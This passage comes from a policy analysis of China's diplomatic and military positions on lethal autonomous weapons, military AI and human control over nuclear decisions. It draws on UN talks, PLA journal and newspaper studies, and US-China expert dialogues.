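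The swarm falls into this gap, as does the hypothetical navy drone that keeps hunting after jamming cuts its radio link. The drone doesn't meet China's definition of unacceptable, because it looks for patrol craft and doesn't learn, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it once the link is gone. China proposes to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, but has no proposal for a drone that is neither.

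### How much human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer to start with the human operator rather than the machine's features, and they usually use the term "meaningful human control". *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), an article by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako, explains the term as a requirement that people keep enough oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, especially choosing targets and attacking them.

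The dispute is mostly about what "enough" means. On the strictest reading, a person must approve each attack, which specialists call being "in the loop". A person "on the loop" only supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Mako thinks China's position is closer to supervision. The sailor beside the automatic gun would meet that standard, although he could do little more than watch in three and a half seconds.

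Like China, Canada accepts supervision. At the July 2022 session of the expert group, it held that control over a weapon's whole life need not mean real-time control of every system in every case, according to Acheson (2022) in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*. A person can exercise some control in advance by limiting where a weapon flies, for how long, and what it may attack. For example, the six-hour swarm would be much less worrying over empty sea than over a town.

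At the same session, seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". That ban would be narrow too. It might not cover the swarm, because a commander sent the drones out and is responsible for them. But unlike China's definition, the European text doesn't require a weapon to be indiscriminate or to evolve.

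The two proposals differ more in how they treat the weapons that remain legal. The Europeans wanted states to commit to appropriate human control over those weapons and to measures that reduce the risks. China also supports risk reduction, training for operators and "self-restraint" in research, but its paper lets countries choose their measures "based on their own national situation". In China, the PLA and the leaders who command it would make that choice. Mako points out that China must review the legality of new weapons because it is a party to an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but that it reveals very little about how it does so. He adds that other major powers also share little.

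### Who writes the papers

Diplomats present China's position. Li Song submitted the 2021 paper, and Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to a summit on military AI in 2026. The 2022 paper names no author and credits no officer, engineer or institute.

Parts of the paper suggest that the military helped with it. It divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, the four steps of a model that the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised and that officers in many countries learn. It argues that autonomy in some of these steps need not cause indiscriminate harm. A well-read diplomat could have written this, but the PLA had an obvious interest in the result and probably saw a draft.

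Outsiders eventually learned more about the test ban talks of the 1990s because Zou Yunhua and physicists from the weapons laboratories published under their own names. There is no such account of how the five features were chosen. Engineers may have proposed one of them, "evolution", because they worried about machines that learn in the field, or a general may have added it so that the ban would cover no weapons.

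Either way, the advice concerned how to describe a weapon. Nothing in the paper shows that anyone asked the experts whether China should build one. (Chinese military researchers have debated the ethics of these weapons in their own journals.)

### Is the definition built to permit?

Mako argues that China, by requiring all five features at once, has drawn "a remarkably narrow line" that leaves out many of the systems it is developing. Some of those systems could still break the laws of war, for instance by failing to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded street. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible when a machine chose the target and an officer was only supervising, because blame can be shifted between the officer and the machine.

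The best evidence for his view is China's response when Canada questioned the list in July 2022. Canada's delegate asked whether the emphasis on lethality might allow non-lethal weapons. China's delegation insisted that states must take the five features together, and therefore saw no problem with including lethality. It did not offer to treat any of the features as grounds for a ban on their own. Mako finds the same requirement in China's contributions through 2025. If China had intended the list as an opening bid, it would probably have traded away a feature by then.

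In the paper, the features of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" the five, so others could be added. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban further.

China urges caution in the paper partly because the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses. It warns that broader talks would cause more disagreement between governments and be less likely to achieve anything. It adds that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to use the technology peacefully. For example, a treaty that banned every weapon able to fire by itself would take away the ship's gun that protects a navy against fast missiles, and no country with a large navy would sign it.

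A narrow ban could be worth having if it led to a wider one, and it might be the only kind the major powers would accept under the consensus rule. But there is little sign that they would accept even this one. Russia told the July 2022 session that it saw no legal basis for any new restrictions, and it made no exception for weapons with all five of China's features.

A weak treaty also has a drawback, because once states have formally declared one kind of weapon unacceptable, the owner of the six-hour swarm can point out that the treaty does not cover his drones. The claim that a narrow ban is realistic would be more convincing if China had also accepted binding rules for everything outside the ban. The European proposal came closer to including such rules.

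It is harder to establish whether Chinese officials designed the definition to protect particular PLA projects, because no internal document shows what they intended. But under the definition, none of the three test weapons would have to change, and China has kept the requirement that produces this result for years after other governments objected to parts of it.

China's description of an acceptable weapon is much stricter than the ban, and could be more useful to foreign diplomats. China has written that people must be able to suspend such a weapon "at any time". If the PLA fields a drone that nobody can recall after jamming, another government could quote that phrase and ask which class the drone belongs to. This would give foreign governments a way to hold China to its promise to keep weapons under human control, but they would first have to find out how the drone behaves without its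 communications link.

### Votes and summits

China's diplomats supported a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe" in 2024 and "when the conditions are mature" in October 2025, meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. The five features therefore have a second political use, because as long as China rejects a broader definition, it can maintain that the conditions for negotiating a treaty are not yet mature.

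On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution urging the Geneva talks to complete the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's 2026 review conference. 156 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Abstaining fits China's stated position and spared it from openly opposing a measure that most developing countries supported. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

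Later in November 2025, China told the convention's members that their treaty was "the most appropriate forum" for the subject. China's *Working paper* (2025) called for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns and for decisions by consensus, but did not repeat the five features. The choice of forum matters because China has a veto inside the convention, but governments can also make treaties elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the consensus system and wrote their own treaties, which China, Russia and the United States have not joined.

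Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits on its responsible use, which cover far more than autonomous weapons and produce non-binding declarations. China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and China and the United States both declined.

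At A Coruña, Li Chijiang said countries should give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapon systems under human control at all times. He also said China would continue to pursue intelligentization but would not enter an arms race. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's account, which does not explain why he left without signing the declaration.

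Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper Beijing Daily, did offer reasons. He wrote that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and suspected that the rules would lock in the advantages of Western countries that had started earlier. He added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own military AI. Jin was not speaking for the government, but his last reason is the most informative because it would apply equally to a precisely worded declaration. The complaint about vagueness is also awkward for the government because its own preferred phrase, a "people-centered approach" to military AI, is vague. China's Foreign Ministry has used the phrase without explaining what an officer must do to follow it.

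In March 2026 the Ministry of National Defense, which speaks for the armed forces in public, backed the diplomats' message with a statement in favour of human primacy in military AI. But the ministry does not command the PLA, and "human primacy" is even harder to test than the five features. An officer who approves a machine-generated list of 50 targets is formally in charge, whether he studies it for an hour or a minute.

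### The review conference of November 2026

In September 2026, before the conference, the convention's 128 members agreed in the expert group on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China is a member and could have blocked the text. The agreement did not commit any state to a ban, and since 2022 China has treated the definition of these weapons as separate from the list of unacceptable ones.

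At the conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The proposal failed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was sufficient. Because the United States and Russia objected, China did not need to use its veto.

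The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

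The new mandate will make it harder for China to avoid explaining how it would treat weapons that fall between its two classes. Delegates who draft rules for autonomous weapons will have to decide what to do about drones that choose their own targets and can't be recalled, even those that attack only ships and never learn. China can agree to restrict such drones, argue that they are acceptable, or use the consensus rule to keep them out of the text.

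## What Chinese military researchers write about AI and command

PLA officers and defence engineers write openly in Chinese-language journals about why AI might fail in war. Their articles are the closest thing outsiders have to the technical assessments that reach China's leaders, but nobody outside knows whether the leaders' staff read them. Authors who hope for promotion will also be careful about which failures they describe.

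### Obstacles the engineers describe

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's CSET, draws on 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors at PLA units, universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 came from people at ministries or ordinary companies, or gave no affiliation.

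Chinese military researchers make some of their most specific complaints about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some researchers thought even a real battle would be hard to learn from. Software learns to recognise targets from correctly labelled examples, and after a confused fight against an enemy who uses decoys, nobody may know the right labels.

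The imaginary navy drone, which keeps hunting for patrol craft after jamming cuts its radio link, would face other obstacles. Several authors wrote that sensors struggle to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters. Others described how jamming breaks the link between a drone and its ground station. Some of them wanted better networks, but others wanted drones to have more autonomy and depend less on the link, which would also reduce human control.

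The researchers also doubted whether soldiers could trust AI. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network recommends one target over another, so an officer may ignore good advice or follow bad advice too readily. An enemy could also slip false examples into the training data. Testing can't remove these doubts, because no test range can reproduce every situation a weapon will encounter, and the PLA lacked agreed standards for the tests it could run. Some researchers wanted engineers to test each part of a system alone and then with the others, since a drone that works by itself may fail in a swarm.

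Even so, the researchers mostly seemed to favour building the weapons. They advised on how to make military AI work, and at least one explicitly urged caution in using it.

Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so when an author recommended improving something, Bresnick took this as a sign that it was weak. That is reasonable, but authors can have other motives. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones and that the state should fund the companies that make them. He may be right about the sensors, but he was also asking for money for his own industry.

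Bresnick adds that many authors probably had no access to the PLA's most advanced systems, and that those with access could not write about them. He does not claim that the authors influenced anyone in the PLA.

Most of the writers believed the United States was ahead in military AI, but their belief is poor evidence of where China stands. In an earlier study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. They also often cited the American lead as a reason to speed up Chinese research. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, likewise found admiration for American AI and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. These views are more modest than those of Liu Guozhi, who spoke in 2017 of overtaking on the bend.

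### Which dangers a search can find

In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. PLA writers were still complaining about data, and they had new worries about chatbots. They warned about hallucinations, the false statements that a language model can produce as fluently as true ones, and about "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only what the software has selected.

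Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, which advises the PLA's leaders, gave similar warnings. In *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限*, Sun, Li and two colleagues (2024) examined what tools like ChatGPT could do for command and concluded that the tools could greatly improve intelligence or lead to "catastrophic consequences".

Wang and colleagues found little about two other dangers, AI escaping control and AI making a war escalate. But most of the authors Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could make the balance between nuclear powers less stable. The two studies searched in different ways, so this difference may not mean that PLA researchers had stopped worrying about escalation. Bresnick looked for articles that combined AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so he was bound to find some about escalation. Wang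 and colleagues drew on 16 journals, many of them engineering titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose authors have less reason to discuss how wars start.

Wang and colleagues suggest other explanations. PLA researchers may not appreciate these dangers, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilians. In a partial exception, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, to intervene abroad.

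### Whose ethics, and whose control

Chinese writers also argue about what military AI should be allowed to do. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) mapped this debate in official, military and academic sources and found three principles that define it.

The first bases ethics on sovereignty instead of universal rules, which in practice would let each state decide what counts as responsible use of a weapon. China's 2022 working paper at the United Nations similarly left countries to choose their own measures for weapons that remain legal.

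The second principle is that humans must stay in control under the Party's leadership. This could give China's leaders a reason to limit autonomous weapons, whatever they think about civilian casualties, because such weapons could start a fight without the Party, to which that decision belongs. But the same principle could favour automation if the leaders trusted the software more than their generals. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that continued corruption at the top of the PLA might lead China's leaders to seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers.

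The third principle is deliberate ambiguity, which Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson think helps China balance international cooperation against national security. In a March 2026 statement on human primacy, for example, the Ministry of National Defense objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" (China Daily, 2026). The word "excessively" lets the ministry object without saying how much AI influence it would accept.

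People can also be vague because they haven't made up their minds. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between people and weapons. According to Wang and colleagues, state television reported in January 2026 that one operator at the National University of Defense Technology could control more than 200 drones. The operator can't watch 200 drones at once, so whether he is in control depends on a definition that China has not supplied.

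### The commander in the army's newspaper

PLA Daily is the CMC's official newspaper and prints nothing without authorisation, so its articles show what the military leadership is willing to let its officers read. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) collected more than 145,000 of these articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control.

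He then counted how many articles assigned the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander in operations that use AI. His program searched the full text for wording such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility", and nobody sorted the articles by hand.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Total growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 160% | 14.6% |
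| Give the commander final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 240% | 19.1% |

The second group grew faster, from 4.7 to 6.1 percent of the first. However, many articles about AI cover subjects where a commander's authority is irrelevant, such as warehouse robots. A fairer comparison is with articles that link AI to command, which Lim says roughly tripled. If articles about final authority had also tripled, there would have been 135 in 2025 instead of 153. The imprecision of "roughly" could account for most of that 18-article difference, so the figures are only weak evidence that PLA Daily is giving the principle more emphasis. They do show that the newspaper has kept stating the principle as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

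The counts can't show what officers believe, as Lim acknowledges, or how the PLA's weapons work. A keyword search also counts a slogan in the last line the same as a full page of argument. The principle itself permits a good deal of automation. Some PLA Daily articles describe commanders who give limited autonomy to a machine and keep the right to step in. An admiral who launched the imaginary drone could say he had made the final decision, even though nobody could recall the drone once jamming began.

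The main argument in these articles is a practical one, that only a human can command because only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim found that articles framed the issue in operational terms well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. This is in some tension with Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson's finding that Party-led control is a defining principle, although they drew on a wider range of sources. Because the PLA is the Party's army, its writers may see no need to mention the Party each time they mention a commander. Lim adds that officers who defend a commander's authority in professional language may also be protecting their own standing against both political officials and software.

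Lim contrasts the newspaper's position with a theory from Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) in *China's AI Arsenal*. By his account, they argue that China's leaders don't fully trust the military chain of command and may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim goes further and says Xi may be betting that military AI can offset the damage from the purges, which have left the CMC with two members.

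PLA Daily contains almost no support for the idea that AI could replace commanders. This is weak evidence against the theory that Xi wants AI because his generals are inadequate, since an official newspaper could hardly print that. The evidence for the theory is also weak, because Lim quotes no statement by Xi to this effect and the PLA would have reasons to buy AI even if Xi trusted all his generals. Nouwens found that PLA researchers consider AI-enabled command a distant prospect because of political risk, unreliable software, and a shortage of skilled people and trustworthy data.

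### Bad data and false reports

About 340 of the articles Lim collected connect AI with the quality or management of data. There were nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some are technically detailed, including one that explains how a model trained on unrepresentative data might direct fire at secondary targets.

Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 PLA Daily articles a year. The newspaper used the phrase for "data fabrication" 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

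An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may exaggerate his unit's readiness, and the exaggeration may end up in the data that military AI uses. Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found no article that made this connection. The articles that mentioned both AI and false data were about cheating in civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical flaws. Neither Bresnick nor Wang and colleagues include falsified reports among the data problems they list, though most of Bresnick's articles appeared before the worst of the purge.

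Lim offers two readings of this silence. PLA writers may understand the problem but be unable to publish anything about it, because they would have to blame Xi's own campaign for making officers lie. Or they may not have noticed the problem. Lim thinks open sources can't show which reading is right, and he rests his argument only on the first.

The first reading is also more plausible. The CMC knows that units fake their results, and PLA engineers know that bad data ruins a model, so it would be surprising if nobody had connected the two. An author might have made the point indirectly, in words that Lim's searches would miss.

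Lim argues that even on this reading, the PLA can't deal with a problem that can't be named in its own press. That goes too far, since officers could discuss it in the internal journals that Wang and colleagues mention, or in a classified memo. But a programmer at a private company who builds software for the PLA may never see those journals, and he wouldn't learn from the newspaper that the readiness figures he receives might be invented.

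### How a false report reaches the software

Suppose only 24 of a battalion's 40 attack drones can fly. The commander fears an investigation, so he reports that 36 are ready. His report goes into a decision-support system, software that combines information from many units and proposes options to a senior commander.

The senior commander needs 30 drones for a strike. The software recommends the first battalion because the second has honestly reported that only 28 of its 40 drones are ready. On the day, the first battalion launches 24 drones, four fewer than the second would have sent.

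The false figure can also do harm later, if engineers use old reports to train a new model. Suppose the first battalion services its drones every 200 flying hours, and an officer reports that 90 percent are ready when the true figure is 60 percent. A model trained on that report would overrate the schedule and recommend it to every other battalion, including those that reported honestly.

More reports would not necessarily solve the problem. Honest mistakes partly cancel out, because some are too high and others too low, but frightened officers nearly all err in the same direction. A programmer could correct for a uniform exaggeration, but some officers exaggerate a lot and others not at all. An experienced chief of staff might know whose figures to doubt, but the software lacks that information unless someone supplies it, and its recommendation may look more exact than the reports behind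 it.

Lim points out that systems that learn mainly from sensors are much less exposed to false reports. The imaginary drone's recognition software learns from pictures of ships, and a false count of working drones doesn't change those pictures. The same is true of software that tracks submarines by sound. Camouflage and decoys can still fool these systems, and people still have to report how well they work. An engineer who is afraid of delaying the drone might report that in the rain it mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft five times in 100, when the true figure is 19. The false report wouldn't make the software worse, but the officer who launches the drone would trust it more than he should.

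Sensors could also expose some of the lies. If a drone recorded its flying hours and faults, inspectors could check those records when a commander called it ready and find that it had not flown for months. Wang and colleagues found PLA research on predicting equipment failures, and Chinese media reported that the PLA used AI to register and monitor equipment for its September 2025 parade. The CMC's new rules against faked readiness give inspectors a reason to want such records. Lim's vicious circle, in which fear spoils the data, which weakens the AI, is therefore a risk but not inevitable. Outsiders would struggle to measure it because they see neither the reports nor the drones' records.

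### The AI commander in the laboratory

Computer war games give the PLA another source of data that doesn't depend on battalion commanders reporting honestly, although a game built on false readiness figures would produce results with the same errors. One of these games became known abroad in 2024 as evidence of Chinese restraint.

Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had built a "virtual commander" with supreme authority over all branches of the PLA in large simulated wars. Chen wrote that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and that the program was "strictly confined to a laboratory". He linked these limits to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the CMC can mobilise the PLA.

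*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) appears to be the research behind the story. It has the same lead author and subject, although it came out in a February 2025 issue and Chen dates the paper to May 2024. According to the abstract, existing simulations of joint operations are hard to run without people because they lack a simulated commander able to make intelligent decisions. The researchers therefore designed a program that imitates how a human commander thinks, so that a simulation could run with no person in the loop.

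The abstract doesn't mention a ban on AI command or confining the AI to a laboratory. Chen reported that the team offered a "viable" solution to the dilemma that military AI brings both potential and risk. In the abstract, the "feasible solution" is to the difficulty of running simulations without people. The virtual commander stays in a laboratory because it is a tool for simulations. Chen may have had other grounds for reporting a ban, and the CMC does have sole authority to mobilise the PLA, but an experiment in running simulations without people is poor evidence for such a ban.

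BGR (2024), an American technology site, then repeated both the ban and the confinement to a laboratory. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* attributed the words "The Party Commands the Gun" to the research paper, but Chen had used them in his own explanation. Readers of that version would think PLA scientists had themselves set out a political limit on their invention.

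News reports can also make the PLA look more advanced than it is. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined a South China Morning Post story about PLA researchers who had experimented with Baidu's chatbot, Ernie. The researchers had typed in questions and written down the answers, as any customer could.

The virtual commander may be a step towards AI command. The Joint Operations College is a serious centre for this work. One of its professors, Hu Xiaofeng, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system, and Xi personally signed an order commending him, according to the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Nouwens expects the PLA to use better simulations to train officers who have never fought a war and to produce data for an eventual "command brain".

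## Human control over nuclear weapons and the US-China expert dialogues

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's summary. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. For the next two years, this was the only commitment on military AI that the leaders of both countries had endorsed.

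By then, Chinese and American experts had been holding unofficial talks on military AI for five years. They have discussed much of what the Lima statement leaves open, including what "human control" means. The Chinese participants who publish on the subject are mostly university researchers, but the PLA would have to put their answers into practice.

### What the Lima statement covers

The commitment is one sentence in a meeting summary. It doesn't define "control" or "decision" or provide a way to check whether either country keeps the promise. Read literally, it applies to only one step in a nuclear strike, although software could help with every step.

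| Step | What AI might do | Covered by the Lima wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether a signal is an incoming missile | No |
| Advice | Recommend targets and a time to fire | No |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Transmission | Route the order to missile units | Unclear |
| Delivery | Steer the missile past defences | No |

The earlier steps matter because a leader can only act on the information he receives. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Suppose that software had done Petrov's job, put the chance of an attack at 95 percent and recommended firing back within eight minutes. If the leader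 had agreed, the launch would have been consistent with the Lima statement because a human would have made the decision.

This gap is more serious for China than it used to be. A country that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating has time to discover a false alarm. But the PLA was already working in 2019 towards launching on warning, which would leave its leaders only minutes to discover one.

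The United States had promised more on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover warning and advice, and "executing" would cover transmission. The sentence agreed with China contains neither word. It isn't publicly known whether China rejected the broader version or American negotiators never offered it.

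Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that AI enters nuclear systems at many points, so governments have to manage more than who controls a launch. His essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In the same collection, Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic". He thinks China and the United States should also consider the possible benefits of such AI and look for narrower limits that both could accept.

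Many missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and Sun has written elsewhere that telling the two roles apart is often technically infeasible. A limit on AI in nuclear missiles could therefore restrict conventional missiles too, which would give the PLA a strong reason to oppose the limit.

Xi probably gave up very little by making the Lima promise. He alone has the final word on the PLA's most important decisions, and letting a computer launch missiles would reduce that power. But the promise does rule out a machine that retaliates automatically after an enemy has killed the leadership, which Soviet designers considered during the Cold War.

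### From Biden to Trump

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and a summary of a conversation doesn't legally bind his successor. Chinese scholars have continued to treat the commitment as valid. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, called it "a valuable precedent" in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025).

Xiao and Sun, researchers at the same centre, describe the sentence differently. Xiao refers to control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the White House did. Sun describes a principle that nuclear weapons "are always under human control", which could also cover how an army guards, moves and guides them. The two governments could also differ in how they describe the sentence.

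Neither country seems to have taken the sentence as a reason to keep AI out of its nuclear forces. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that she still considered the principle an important point of agreement.

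Donald Trump may since have added a second commitment. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi had called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, which makes Bessent's account plausible. But his remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an agreed text.

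The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, is much wider than the Lima statement because it covers every military decision that uses AI. It is also weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, the admiral who launches the imaginary navy drone is involved, even though nobody can recall the drone once it is jammed.

Sun has suggested persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle. Britain and France had already declared a similar one with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the hard one to persuade. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on the same day as the Trump-Xi talks. The three leaders produced only general language on nuclear risks and no specific steps, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

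### Fourteen rounds of talks

CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, played a leading role in the early years. The American participants include Colin Kahl, who was in charge of policy at the Pentagon for part of Biden's presidency. Xiao and Sun take part on the Chinese side, as does Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai.

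The Chinese hosts have ties to the government. CISS says it does research commissioned by national ministries, and names those of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. It doesn't name the Ministry of National Defense or any part of the PLA.

Some of the participants' work deals with how an accident could turn into a war. Xiao's essay was a reply to one of the same title by Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Sisson divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases. First, a technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis. Then the weapon acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds. If the imaginary navy drone mistook a foreign fishing boat for a patrol craft, the software's error would be the first phase, the attack the second, and the deaths of the crew the third. The foreign navy might then respond by sending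 its own drones, which could also fail.

Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, wanted the two governments to agree on which of these dangers to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by the severity of its effects, but nobody has good figures for the probability. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sisson found no reason to trust any one method more than the others. Sun preferred to start with systems close to deployment while watching for newer ones that might arrive suddenly.

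Kahl was more worried about whether any agreement could work. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI can look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors would need so much access that each side might suspect the other of spying. He therefore proposed steps that require less access:

- notice of exercises with drone swarms, and a report afterwards on safety lessons
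- exchanges on how each side tests military AI, without sharing code
- a human's approval before any weapon is fired in routine encounters, such as when fighter jets intercept a foreign aircraft
- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems

The last of these would add to the Lima statement. The third might do more good in an ordinary year, because American and Chinese ships and aircraft often meet in the western Pacific. But each side would still have to take the other's word that a person had given the approval.

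Sun raised the same problem in his reply. He wrote that in many systems that supposedly keep a person in charge, the person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. He didn't say which countries' systems he meant. He wanted countries to be able to demonstrate that their human control was real.

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group in Geneva, co-hosted a similar dialogue with Europeans. Experts from think tanks, international organisations, companies and universities met four times in 2024 and 2025. In one of their scenarios, software that advises naval commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one. The participants worried about poor training data and the lack of agreed procedures for agencies in different countries to contact each other after such a mistake. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial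 Intelligence* (2026) also records their view that armed forces should sometimes slow down AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgment.

An officer at sea might answer that a slower decision could mean losing the ship. The dialogue's organisers recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers in future, apparently because the discussions had lacked people who could raise such points.

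### The same words in two languages

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found that each needed to know what the other meant by common terms, so each published its own glossary. The American one, Brookings (2024), has since gained ten terms. Its definitions draw on US government documents where possible, but they are not official.

The American glossary sets three conditions for "meaningful human control". Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure the action is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

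If these conditions applied to the Lima statement, a leader with eight minutes and a single unexplained computer warning would probably fail the second one. Human control over the decision would then depend on the quality of the warning system, which the statement's literal wording does not cover. China has not accepted this definition for nuclear weapons, and the American government has not adopted the glossary.

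"Autonomous weapon" shows how far apart the two countries could be while using the same words. In the American glossary, it means a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The ship's gun in automatic mode is therefore autonomous. In the paper that China's diplomats gave the United Nations in 2022, full autonomy requires the absence of human intervention during the whole task, so a gun with a sailor beside it may not qualify. (The UN paper states the government's position, and the Tsinghua scholars may define the term differently.)

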